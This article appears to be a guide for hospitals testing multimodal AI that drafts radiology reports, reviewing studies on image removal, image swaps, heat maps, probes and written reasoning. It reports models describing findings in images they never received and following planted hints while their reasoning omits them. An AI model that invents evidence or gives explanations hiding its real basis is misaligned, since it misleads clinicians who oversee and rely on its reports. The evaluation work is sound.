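An experiment by Asadi and colleagues avoids this weakness. They took a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images and fine-tuned it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading multimodal model they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 similar questions, so the result doesn't suggest that a text model can do their job. But it does show that a model can get a top score using only the wording of the questions, so a high ReXVQA score in a vendor's advertising doesn't show that its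 model reads X-rays.

Testers often look for such giveaways by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 generally did worse under that instruction than when they said nothing about the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23, better in 5 and the same in 2. The researchers suspect that a model behaving as if it had an image uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing openly, but they have not identified the mechanism. The guessing prompt also asked for a reason, which may itself have changed the answers. Either way, a hospital should remove the image without telling the model.

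To apply B-Clean to an existing test, testers first have every candidate model answer all the questions without images. They discard any question that at least one model got right, then compare the models on the rest with the images restored. This removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three tests. On MicroVQA, which covers microscopy, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68.8% to 23.2%. The models' ranking changed on two of the three tests.

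Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores can only be used to compare models that took part in the cleaning, and that some compromised questions may remain. B-Clean can also remove sound questions because of lucky guesses. If three models picked at random among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions, so B-Clean would remove nearly half of a sound test. The questions that remain include those on which the text misled every model. A model that ignored images and always gave the same answers would score zero on those, which could explain why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from random picking. B-Clean can help a buyer choose between two vendors' models, but it can't estimate how often either will be right.

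### The history is evidence too

A clinician would also do well on many of these questions from the history alone. Cough and fever make pneumonia more likely, and good doctors take them into account. High accuracy without images is therefore not a fault in itself, and it is roughly what one should expect on the JAMA questions.

The objection is weaker for the 175 NEJM questions, which Gu and colleagues chose because the text held no clues to the diagnosis. Nor does the objection excuse mirages. A clinician who hasn't seen the film can write "probably pneumonia, going by the history" and ask for the film. Asadi and colleagues likewise expect a model to decline and request the missing image. A draft that reports shadowing at the right lung base without the film presents a guess from the history as a reading of the image.

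### Dividing the credit between image and text

Removing the image shows how well the model performs with the text alone. Testers also need to measure its performance with the image alone to work out how much each input contributes.

Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff, give each input the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

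credit to image = ½ × [(image alone − neither) + (both − text alone)]

credit to text = ½ × [(text alone − neither) + (both − image alone)]

GPT-5 scored 66.28% on the 175 questions with both the image and the text, and 37.71% with the text alone. With neither, it would be expected to score 20% by chance. Gu and colleagues did not test the image alone. Suppose it would have scored 20%. The image's contribution is the average of its gain over chance on its own (0 points) and its gain when added to the text (28.57 points), which is 14.3 points. The text then contributes 32.0 points. If the image alone would have scored 60%, the image contributes 34.3 points and the text 12.0. Both splits add up to the same 46.3 points above chance and fit the published results. Without an image-only test, we can't tell whether GPT-5 relies mostly on the text or mostly on the image for these questions.

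An image-only run is awkward in a multiple-choice test because the options are text and, as stress test 4 showed, reveal some information about the answer. It is easier with the hospital's drafting model. Staff keep the instruction to write a report and leave out the referral note and the old records. With three inputs to include or leave out (the image, the note and the records), the full calculation takes 2³, or eight, runs per patient.

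Shapley values have limits even when all the runs exist. If the image and the note are informative only in combination, the formula splits the gain equally by convention. The result also depends on which patients are included. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records*, used a Shapley-based method on models that predict outcomes in intensive care. Vital signs got the most credit and X-rays little, but the X-rays' share rose substantially among patients with complete records.

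### Swapping the image

Swapping the image is a harder test than removing it because the model still gets a proper medical image, so there is no reason for a refusal. In stress test 5, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 NEJM questions with one that fitted an originally wrong option, which changed the right answer but not the text. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on learned pairings of images and answers than on interpreting the image.

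That may be too harsh. GPT-5 scored above 17%, the most it could have scored by keeping its original answers, so it followed the new image in a good share of cases. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that the new images may be harder to read. To separate these explanations, testers can count how many wrong answers repeat the old answer, which suggests that the model ignored the swap, and how many are a third option, which suggests a difficult image. They can also give the swapped images to clinicians to check how hard they are to read.

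In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) improved the design by using two swaps. They asked AI systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions, mostly about whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding. They then replaced the X-ray with another patient's, which either matched the original on that finding or had the opposite result. A system that read every X-ray correctly would keep its answer after a matching swap and change it after an opposite one. The systems included the 2026 models Gemma 4, Mistral Small 4 and MedGemma 1.5.

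| System | Correct answers changed after a matching swap | Correct answers changed after an opposite swap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Image-only classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% |

The difference between the two columns matters more than the value in either one. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about as often when the finding was the same as when it was reversed, so the image affected its answers without helping it identify the finding. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question. A version of MedGemma that received only text scored 55.3% on the whole set, higher than both models. It scored 91.8% on a block of questions where every finding was present, mostly by answering yes.

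Gemma 4 and MedGemma 1.5 clearly use the image, yet they kept nearly half of their correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one that showed the opposite. Some of these unchanged answers are due to ordinary misreading. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. Anyone can download these models. The commercial models in the Microsoft and Stanford studies date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since replaced them, so a hospital offered a newer one has to run the swap tests itself.

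A tester can check whether a model relies on the image or the text by swapping the images in old cases. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's draft reports correctly identified pneumonia in 100 patients. The tester keeps the patients' notes and records but replaces their X-rays with clear ones. If 40 of the new drafts still report pneumonia, either the note or the records were enough to produce the finding in those cases, or the model misread a clear X-ray. Running the same clear X-rays with a neutral note would show which happened. A model that stops reporting pneumonia after the swap may still have been responding to a scanner's marks instead of the lungs, because the swap replaces those marks too.

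### Setting the image against the text

A conflict test gives the model an image and a text that support different answers. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) pairs X-rays with histories from patients who had the opposite diagnosis. In every model tested, including leading commercial ones, changing the text hurt performance far more than changing the image, and models often switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when given the misleading history.

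*When Prompts Mislead* (2026) tests models with images and prompts that directly contradict each other. Software outlines the real abnormality in a photograph of the retina, and the prompt then states that the findings suggest a different one. The paper measures what it calls textual dominance as the drop in accuracy when the false statement is added to the outlined image.

A model is sometimes right to follow the text over the image. If the film is blurred and the history is clear, a radiologist would rely on the history too. A test that gives the model conflicting inputs therefore means little unless the testers know which input was correct in each case and report results separately for cases where the image was correct and cases where the text was.

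*CheXFuse* (2026) presents a chest X-ray classifier that combines the image with masked report text. In 38 test cases, an image-only version and a text-only version disagreed in all three training runs. The combined model gave the same answer as the text-only version in all 38. That answer was right in 37 cases and missed an abnormality in the other, where the image-only version was right. The paper takes the 37 correct answers as evidence that the model resolves conflicts reliably, but always using the text-only answer would have produced the same score.

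The hospital should therefore include both cases where the note is wrong and cases where the film is misleading in its conflict set. If there are 50 of each (again illustrative numbers), a model that always follows the note gets 50 of 100 right, and so does one that always follows the film. To tell them apart, the hospital has to count the correct answers separately for each kind of case.

### Missing, outdated and misfiled inputs

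The tests so far use artificial changes to reveal what a model relies on. Hospitals also need to know what happens when their own systems fail, which depends on the kind of failure. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) distinguishes six conditions: the real image, a uniform grey image, the real image with its patches shuffled, no image, a similar image with a different answer, and a corrupted image.

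A model can respond quite differently to a missing image, an unrelated image and random noise. Lotfinia and colleagues found that Gemma 4 declined all 1,852 questions about findings when it received no image. Given a photograph of a cat, it declined 1,599 of them, usually with the words "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest." Given random visual noise, it declined only 840 and answered no to the rest. A hospital that tested its report-drafting model only by leaving out the image would conclude that the model was safe, and would miss the risk that a corrupted file could produce a reassuring report.

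Outdated text is a more ordinary problem, since the drafting model reads old reports by design. Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar situation in *ModaLens*. They gave MedGemma 27B a chest X-ray, its report and 14 yes-or-no questions. They then replaced the X-ray, nearly always with one from another examination of the same patient, and left the report unchanged. Across 3,199 cases, the model changed its answer on 4.26% of questions when it had the report and on 20.94% when it didn't.

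The finding in question differed between the two examinations in only about a fifth of the trials, so most of the answers should not have changed. A more worrying result came from a run of the same test with slightly different wording, in which the model with the report changed its answer about as often when the finding differed (4.3%) as when it did not (4.8%). A prompt warning that the report might be wrong and might not describe the image made almost no difference, so a hospital can't fix the problem by adding such a warning. Software had extracted the "correct" findings from written reports and no radiologist had checked them against the films, which weakens the measurements. Without the report, MedGemma also answered yes to five of the questions nearly every time, so removing the report did not make it good at reading X-rays.

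A misfiled image is even harder for a model to detect. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on questions paired with a blank image, an image from a different field, or an image of the right kind from another case. Before extra training, the models answered as if they had the right image in 45% to 88% of these trials. Ahmed and colleagues then trained the models to refuse such mismatches, and the rate fell to between 3% and 18%. The models stopped answering questions paired with blank images. Most of the remaining errors involved images of the right kind from the wrong case, as when a hospital files one patient's chest X-ray under another's name. The training also made one of the models refuse between 3.5% and 25% of valid images, depending on the random starting point.

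Even a reader who interprets every image correctly could miss one filed under the wrong patient if it looked plausible for that patient. Software that checks whether the patient identifiers match across all inputs before the model runs would catch many of these errors with little effort.

### When an added input improves results

Ahmed and colleagues also explain why ordinary training lets a model ignore its images, and their explanation helps to predict when an added input is worth having. Training minimises a loss, which is a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. They compare the best possible model with the best one that never uses the image:

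loss without the image − loss with the image = I(answer; image | text)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the amount by which the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the text is known. If the text nearly settles the answer, a model that ignores the image incurs almost no penalty, so training does little to make it use the image. The image can hardly improve results in such cases, because it adds little information to the text.

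Yu and colleagues compared models that used the first 24 hours of data to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital and which would stay more than three days. The records covered about 73,000 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. The scores below are the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

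| Inputs (best version of each) | Death in hospital | Stay over three days |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics and vital signs | 0.878 | 0.841 |
| The same, plus chest X-rays | 0.880 | 0.843 |
| The same, plus radiology reports | 0.894 | 0.853 |
| The same, plus both | 0.892 | 0.850 |

Reports helped a little, X-rays hardly helped at all, and adding the X-rays to the reports brought no gain. The slight fall when both were used is well within the margin of error. Yu and colleagues suggest that missing data or their simple way of combining the inputs may explain the lack of gain. Another likely reason is that the radiologists' reports already described much of what the X-rays show.

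This is a fair use of reports when the aim is to predict death, but it would invalidate a test of the drafting model, because today's report does not exist until somebody writes it. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026) distinguishes the indication, which a doctor writes before the X-ray to explain the request, from the findings and impression, which a radiologist writes afterwards. Many public datasets take their correct answers from the findings and impression, so a model that receives these sections as input can copy the answer. The vendor can present the result as a benefit of combining image and text. The hospital should ask which text the model received in any such comparison.

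Missing inputs also limit the benefit. In *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a review of AI for conditions such as stroke and dementia, Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026) conclude that multimodal models can beat single-modality ones when every input is present and in a consistent format. But studies often select patients who have had all the expensive tests, and a model that needs a brain scan, a fluid sample and a memory test may be impractical outside a research clinic. Suppose 600 of the hospital's 1,000 emergency patients have an earlier chest X-ray on file. A vendor's result from patients who all had one doesn't show how well the model would work for the other 400. The hospital needs to compare drafts from the image alone, the image with the note, and the image with the note and records, on the same patients and without filling the gaps in their records.

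## Testing whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its output

Suppose the hospital's model is given a clear chest X-ray and a referral note that mentions cough and fever. It takes "pneumonia" from the note and reports "patchy shadowing at the right lung base, in keeping with pneumonia". When asked for its reasons, it writes that an ill-defined opacity in the right lower zone partly hides the edge of the diaphragm, and that the lung has not lost volume, so pneumonia is more likely than a collapse. A radiologist would accept this reasoning from a trainee if the opacity existed, but the model would have written much the same about any film.

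This rationale is plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, but it is not faithful, because it does not give the real reason for the output. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. A radiologist would find it absurd that a draft report listed pneumonia because the film carried a portable scanner's marks, but if that is the true reason, hospital staff need to know it.

An explanation can be wrong about the patient and still be faithful to the model. If a model misreads two overlapping ribs as a shadow, bases its output on that shadow and cites it, the explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A radiologist can catch the misreading by looking at the film.

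Because nobody can look up the true reason for an output, testers have to check an explanation by intervening. They change a factor cited in the explanation, or the model itself, and see whether the output or the explanation changes as it should.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that supposedly influenced an output most. The simplest kind uses a gradient. If x is the image, as a list of pixel values, and S(x) is the model's score for a finding, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define the gradient map as:

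E(x) = ∂S/∂x

For each pixel, this is how fast the score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. The weakness is that a score can level off. Suppose a pixel's brightness can run from 0 to 2, and the score rises with it up to a brightness of 1 and then stays flat. At brightness 2 the gradient is zero, although the pixel has raised the score by a full point. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline x̄, such as a black image, to the real one:

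E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying that average by the change in brightness, 2, gives the pixel the full 1 point.

Grad-CAM, which is common in medical imaging, uses gradients at a late layer of the model instead of at the pixels. That layer divides the image into a coarse grid, so the resulting heatmap shows a soft blob rather than scattered dots.

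A drafting model is harder to test because it has no single score for pneumonia. The tester has to pick a number to explain, such as the probability of the word "pneumonia" at that point in the draft, and choosing a different word in the same sentence may produce a different map. Some tools instead display attention, which is the weight the model gives each image vector when it mixes them. A large weight means that much of a vector went into the mix, but the vector may still have made no difference to the word.

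A heatmap can mislead more seriously when the model also reads text, because software usually scales the colours so that the hottest spot is bright red, however little the image mattered overall. The X-ray would still have a red patch on it even if the referral note accounted for nearly all of the score.

### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that any heat map should pass. The tester replaces the model's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, and makes a new heat map at each step. By the end, nothing the model learned in training remains, so a heat map that still looks the same cannot have reflected that learning.

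The plain gradient map and Grad-CAM changed when the model's layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the model, did not change, either alone or combined with Grad-CAM. With integrated gradients, the values behind the maps changed, and positive and negative influences were scrambled almost at once. But a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that a simple edge detector, which involves no trained model, produces images very similar to some heat maps. People find such a map convincing because it traces the outline of the object in the image.

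The other test randomises the data by shuffling the labels. The tester trains a copy of the model on the shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of the training set, then compares its heat maps with the original model's. If a heat map for a CT scan stays the same when the copy has learned randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot be explaining the link between scan and diagnosis. Guided backpropagation again did badly, because its maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

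Passing the layer-by-layer check is weak evidence that a map reflects how the model reached its output, because a map of random noise would change every time and so pass. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) accordingly describes the check as a necessary condition that even naive methods should meet. Failing may not be conclusive either, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) treats the test as a causal question in which other factors can confound the model's effect on the map. On tasks designed with this confounding in mind, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient did equally well.

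### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays to provide the reference, and three others outlined them again to show how well radiologists agree. The models were image-only classifiers.

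Grad-CAM did best of the seven, but its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6% worse than the second group of radiologists managed. When only the hottest point had to fall inside the outline, it was 29.4% worse. It had most trouble with findings that were small, complex in shape or present in several places, and on overlap the gap for lung lesions reached 76%. (On consolidation, the dense shadowing typical of pneumonia, it overlapped the reference better than the radiologists did.)

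The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is the hardest to interpret. The model recognised them very well, ranking an X-ray with a device above one without it 96.9% of the time, but the heat map's hottest point landed on the device in only 36% of cases. The model may have used something else in the image that tends to accompany devices, or it may have used the device and the heat map missed it. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or the heat map.

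Comparing a saliency map with a radiologist's outline tests whether the map highlights the areas where a doctor would look, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. If a model relied on a scanner's marks in the image, a perfectly faithful map would highlight those marks and score close to zero.

### Deleting the marked region

A deletion test measures faithfulness more directly. The tester hides the part of the image that the heatmap scores highest, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. The tester then does the same with a region of equal size elsewhere in the image. If the heatmap is faithful, hiding the highest-scoring region should change the output more. An insertion test instead starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring parts first.

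The comparison with a random region is essential, as *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* illustrates. It restored parts of chest X-rays in the order each heat map suggested and measured how quickly a classifier's score recovered, with 1 as the best possible result. Restoring pixels at random scored 0.683. A version of integrated gradients scored 0.735, but Grad-CAM scored 0.594, worse than random, although its maps had looked more focused and easier to interpret. The paper's advice to use the metric cautiously is fair. Random pixels may do well because they are scattered over the whole chest and preserve its outline. A half-hidden X-ray is also unlike anything in the training data, which may itself change the model's output. And if pneumonia affects both lungs, hiding one side may not change the output even though the model used that side.

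*Saliency-R1* (2026) applies the deletion and insertion tests to a small general-purpose multimodal model, which reads images and text, and reports that its own saliency maps do as well as or better than leading alternatives. This comparison ranks the methods but doesn't show that the best one is good enough for patient care.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) is more relevant to the hospital because it audits medical models that combine images and text. It puts each heat map through three tests:

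1. The map must overlap the radiologists' box more than it overlaps boxes that are shifted, far away or of random size.
2. The map must agree with radiologists' detailed outlines.
3. When the tester covers each of 256 patches of the image in turn, the patches marked as important must be the ones that change the output.

Every image-and-text model failed at least one test, while the control classifiers, trained only on chest X-rays, passed all three. So the tests can be passed, and good results for heat maps on older single-purpose models do not carry over to a model that drafts reports. Only the patch test directly tests faithfulness. The first two have the same limit as Saporta and colleagues' comparison, because a model can fail them even with a faithful heat map if it relies on the wrong part of the image.

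### Altered images and medical concepts

A counterfactual image shows what would have to be different for the output to change. Software, usually a second model that generates images, edits the patient's X-ray just enough to make "pneumonia" disappear from the draft. The radiologist then compares the two versions. The model was responding to the lungs if the edit cleared a shadow from the right lung base, but it was using a shortcut if the edit erased a mark in the corner of the film.

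A heat map can only mark a location, whereas a counterfactual, an edited image that changes the model's output, also shows what about that location mattered. The changed output confirms that the edit had an effect, but not which part of the edit caused it. A generator that removes a shadow from a chest X-ray may also invisibly sharpen the ribs or alter the film's texture, and any of these edits could have changed the output. Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues (2026) warn in *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* that such generators can amplify biases in their data and produce anatomically incorrect images. One counterfactual also shows only one way to change the output. In another patient, the model might have reported the same finding from the referral note alone.

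Concept-based methods use terms that doctors already know. The tester collects X-rays with and without some feature, such as fluid around the lung, and records the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each image. Simple statistics then find the direction in which the activations differ between the two groups. If v is that direction, h the activations for a new patient and S the score for pneumonia, the sensitivity to the concept is the slope of the score along v:

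sensitivity = ∂S(h + εv)/∂ε, at ε = 0

A positive value means that a little more of the concept would raise the score. The hospital could use "taken with a portable scanner" as the concept and test whether that alone pushes the model towards predicting pneumonia. But the method can only test concepts that someone thought to list. Portable films also tend to show sicker patients, so the direction labelled "portable" may partly represent severe illness unless the tester carefully matches the two groups for severity.

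In another design, the model predicts a list of concepts and then calculates its output from that list alone. A clinician can correct an entry and see the output change. This design suits a yes-or-no diagnosis much better than a free-text report, which may mention almost anything.

### Reading the model's activations

Activations, the numbers a model computes internally, might also reveal whether an answer ignored the image. *Mirage Probes* tests this with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property of an answer from the activations. The study first ran each question with and without its image. It labelled an answer "mirage-like" if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, run without the image, answered that it couldn't tell.

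A probe could score well just by learning which topics tend to produce mirages. To limit this, the researchers had a language model reword each question four times and looked for questions where some wordings led to a mirage and others didn't. This gave them pairs with the same image and nearly the same text. They also compared the probes with a simple classifier that uses only the words of the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent on balanced test sets, where guessing scores 50%.

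| Model and question set | Words of the answer only | Probe on the run with the image | Probe on the difference between the two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD (radiology) | 61.9 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 57.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA (medical exams) | 66.7 | 68.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, VQA-RAD | 59.1 | 72.0 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, MMMU-Pro | 54.8 | 57.8 | 79.4 |
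| Qwen3-VL 32B, MedXpertQA | 45.5 | 57.2 | 76.2 |

The probe that sees only the run with the image always does better than the words alone, though sometimes only slightly. The impressive figures in the last column are for a probe that also sees the run without the image. Since the labels come from comparing the two runs, anyone who has both outputs can compare them directly and doesn't need that probe.

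The labels are also only a proxy for whether the model used the image. A model might guess "no pneumonia" without an X-ray and correctly give the same answer when shown a clear one. Its answer would then be labeled mirage-like, even though it may have used the image properly. The paper describes its central result as correlational for this reason.

Even at 75% accuracy, a probe would be unreliable for flagging individual drafts. Suppose that 20 of 100 drafts were written without using the image, and that the probe is right 75% of the time on both kinds of draft. It would correctly flag 15 of those 20 and wrongly flag 20 of the other 80, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

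The paper's more interesting proposal is that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and never engages with visual information. In the other, it builds something like a false image internally and answers as if it had seen it. To measure how much the text gives away, the authors compare the probability of the right answer given the question with its probability given only "What is the answer?":

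index = log P(right answer | question) − log P(right answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, so the wording helped. It averaged −0.41 on VQA-RAD, yet the model still produced mirages, which the authors take to be mostly of the false-image kind. If they are right, removing giveaways from the text will not prevent these mirages. But accuracy didn't improve when the authors trained separate probes on questions that people would need the image to answer, although one might have expected it to if the two kinds were easy to separate. The authors present the idea as a hypothesis, and testing it would require changing the activations and checking whether the answers change.

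A swap test by Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues showed that MedGemma rarely changes its answer when given a different X-ray with the same written report. They then intervened inside the model on 400 cases, blocking its direct access to the words of the report from a chosen layer through the last one. When the block started in the early layers, sensitivity to the swapped image rose to roughly its level without a report. When it started at layer 32 or later, nothing changed. This is causal evidence, which a probe cannot give, that the report affects the answer through the earlier layers. It doesn't show where the model stops using the report, because the information may have spread to other positions by the later layers. Blocking from layer 22 raised sensitivity above the level without a report, which complicates this explanation.

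### Written reasoning

A hospital is most likely to get an explanation in the form of written reasoning, because any language model can produce it. The usual method is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to reason step by step before it answers.

In stress test 6 of *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu and colleagues gave models about 100 questions from the NEJM set and VQA-RAD with such a prompt. Accuracy fell for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. Increasing o3's reasoning on another set of medical image questions improved results only slightly. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the same tendency in general and medical models. They suspect that the models perceive subtle medical features poorly and that further reasoning compounds the first misreading.

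Gu and colleagues also read the explanations themselves and found three recurring patterns:

- The model picks the right answer and supports it with false reasoning, such as a description of something that isn't in the image.
- The model misreads the image at the start, and its later steps reinforce the error.
- The model goes through orderly steps, for instance by describing one region after another, which do not lead to its answer.

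The researchers illustrate the patterns with examples and don't count how often each occurs. When a model misreads an image and reasons from that misreading, its explanation may still be a faithful account of how it went wrong. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 to justify an answer it had given without the image, it described visual findings that it could not have used to reach that answer.

### Editing the reasoning

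Changing a model's written reasoning can show whether that reasoning affects its answer. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) had a medical model write its reasoning about an image, then used another language model to alter exactly one clinical detail, such as "left" to "right" or "enlarged" to "normal". They put the altered text back as if the medical model had just written it, and the medical model then wrote only the answer. If the answer changed to the one the altered reasoning implied, the reasoning had affected it. Rewording the reasoning without changing any clinical facts changed the answer in only 3.3% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 0.5% for MedGemma.

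| Altered detail | LLaVA-Med: answer followed the edit | MedGemma: answer followed the edit |
|---|---|---|
| All details | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Presence or absence | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Size | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Location | 54.5% | 42.1% |
| Density | 47.1% | 38.5% |
| Left or right | 17.2% | 47.4% |

How testers present the edit matters a great deal. When Bhowal and colleagues presented the same altered text as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed it only 33.3% of the time, less than half as often. They stress that both models follow edits to left and right least often. Their table supports this for MedGemma only when the edit is presented as outside evidence; otherwise, MedGemma follows edits to density and location even less. The figures for left and right also rest on just 29 and 38 questions. Still, a rationale that names the left lung is weak evidence that the answer is about the left lung.

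The test covers the step from reasoning to answer but not the step from inputs to reasoning. Bhowal and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that, where scores are high, someone who reads the reasoning is reading what produced the answer. In the opening example, the model may well have based "pneumonia" on the sentence about an opacity, but based that sentence on the words "cough and fever". The radiologist needs to know where that sentence came from.

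A model that resists the edit may still be giving faithful reasons. The altered detail usually contradicts the image, so a model that checked the image again should reject it. In the version of the test with outside evidence, MedGemma's answers changed 12.4 percentage points more often when Bhowal and colleagues replaced the image with a grey square, which suggests that the image had been keeping the model from following the edit.

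### Planting a misleading hint

Testers can use a planted hint to examine the earlier step, from inputs to reasoning. They add a hint that points to a wrong answer, then check whether the model follows it and whether the written reasoning mentions it. For the hospital's model, they could add "outside reader reports right lower lobe pneumonia" to the referral note for a clear chest X-ray.

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, ran such a test on ordinary images, including coloured shapes, with four open models. They planted marks on the image, a misleading sentence in the text, or both. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL on 50 scenes that it had answered correctly without hints:

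| What the model did | Misleading marks on the image | Marks plus misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the hint and mentioned it | 4 | 43 |
| Followed the hint without mentioning it | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted and mentioned it | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted without mentioning it | 3 | 1 |

When only the marks on the image gave a hint, the model followed it in 44 scenes and did not mention it in 40 of those. When the text also gave a hint, the model mentioned a hint far more often but also gave more wrong answers. Of the 49 explanations that accompanied those wrong answers, 41 left out the marks, including 35 that mentioned only the text.

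Asking the model to give its evidence and acknowledge any hints did not make it more accurate. In 40 matched scenes, silent errors fell from six to none, but the total number of errors stayed at 39. Errors rose in seven of the 12 combinations of model and task, fell in three and stayed the same in two.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues conclude that a model can mention a hint and still follow it. Even so, an explanation that mentions the hint is better than one that leaves it out. If a draft report wrongly finds pneumonia and attributes the finding to an outside reader, the radiologist can see where it came from and look again. She could not do this with the 40 errors in which the model did not mention the hint. The models were small and the images were not medical, so the rates are weak evidence about the hospital's product.

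### Linking each sentence to a region or a source

Some report-drafting tools attach a box on the X-ray to each finding, or a reference such as "see report of 3 March". Radiologists can check these more quickly than a paragraph of reasoning. But in most designs, the model learned from examples to write the box's coordinates after a finding, much as it learned to write the finding itself. It can therefore produce a neat box around a region that did not influence the finding.

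*S-Chain* (2025) trains medical models to tie their reasoning to marked regions of an image. When the training supplied these regions as text, the models often used the right anatomical terms but gave little attention to the box coordinates, and their reasoning was invented or incomplete. The paper proposes an extra training penalty to tie the words to the marked part of the image.

Similarly, when a model cites an old report, the radiologist can confirm that the report mentions pneumonia, but not that the model took the finding from it. Babu and colleagues rate the explainability of general language models as "very low" and that of models which retrieve and cite documents as "moderate". These ratings are the reviewers' own and aren't based on a faithfulness test.

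The tester can check both kinds of link by covering the boxed region or taking the cited report out of the file and running the model again. The linked sentence should then disappear or at least change. If it stays the same, it did not depend on that region or report, or not on it alone.

### Predicting the answer on an altered case

If clinicians understand why a model produced an output, they should be able to predict what it will produce when the input changes. The tester shows them a case, the model's draft and the explanation, and describes one change, such as removing "fever" from the note. The clinicians predict whether the new draft will report pneumonia, and the tester runs the model to check. A second group makes the same predictions without seeing the explanation.

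Suppose each group makes 100 predictions. If 60 are right without an explanation and 62 are right with a heat map, the readers learned nothing measurable from the heat map. If 80 are right with written reasoning, the readers learned something true about the model. If only 45 are right with written reasoning, the reasoning misled the readers.

The test works for every kind of explanation and needs no access to the model's parameters. It can fail if the model is usually right on the test cases, because clinicians can then predict its answers from their own medical knowledge. At least half of the cases should therefore be ones where the model's answer is wrong or surprising. The score also depends on how well readers understand the explanation, so a faithful explanation can score poorly.

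### What a hospital can run itself

None of these methods reliably and completely explains a draft that a model wrote from an image, a note and old records. Heat maps have performed worst on models that combine such inputs. A model's written reasoning often affects its answer, but it can leave out the input that mattered. Probing a model, or running experiments that block part of its computation, requires access to its parameters, and researchers have so far tried these methods mainly on open models.

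Removing an input and recording how the draft changes gives the most dependable explanation, though also the crudest. The hospital can do this with any vendor that lets it submit altered cases. The test doesn't show which part of the film mattered, and a draft made without the note may differ partly because few training cases lacked one.

Software that picks words at random can write two different drafts from identical inputs. The hospital should therefore run some unchanged cases several times first, to learn how often a finding comes and goes by itself. It can then test whatever explanation the vendor supplies:

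| Explanation supplied | Change to make | Sign of an unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map or box | Cover the marked region, then an equal area elsewhere | Both changes remove the finding equally often |
| Written reasoning | Plant a false finding in the referral note | The draft repeats it and the reasoning omits the note |
| Reference to an old report | Remove that report | The sentence stays the same |
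| Any | Ask clinicians to predict the draft for an altered case | They predict no better than without the explanation |

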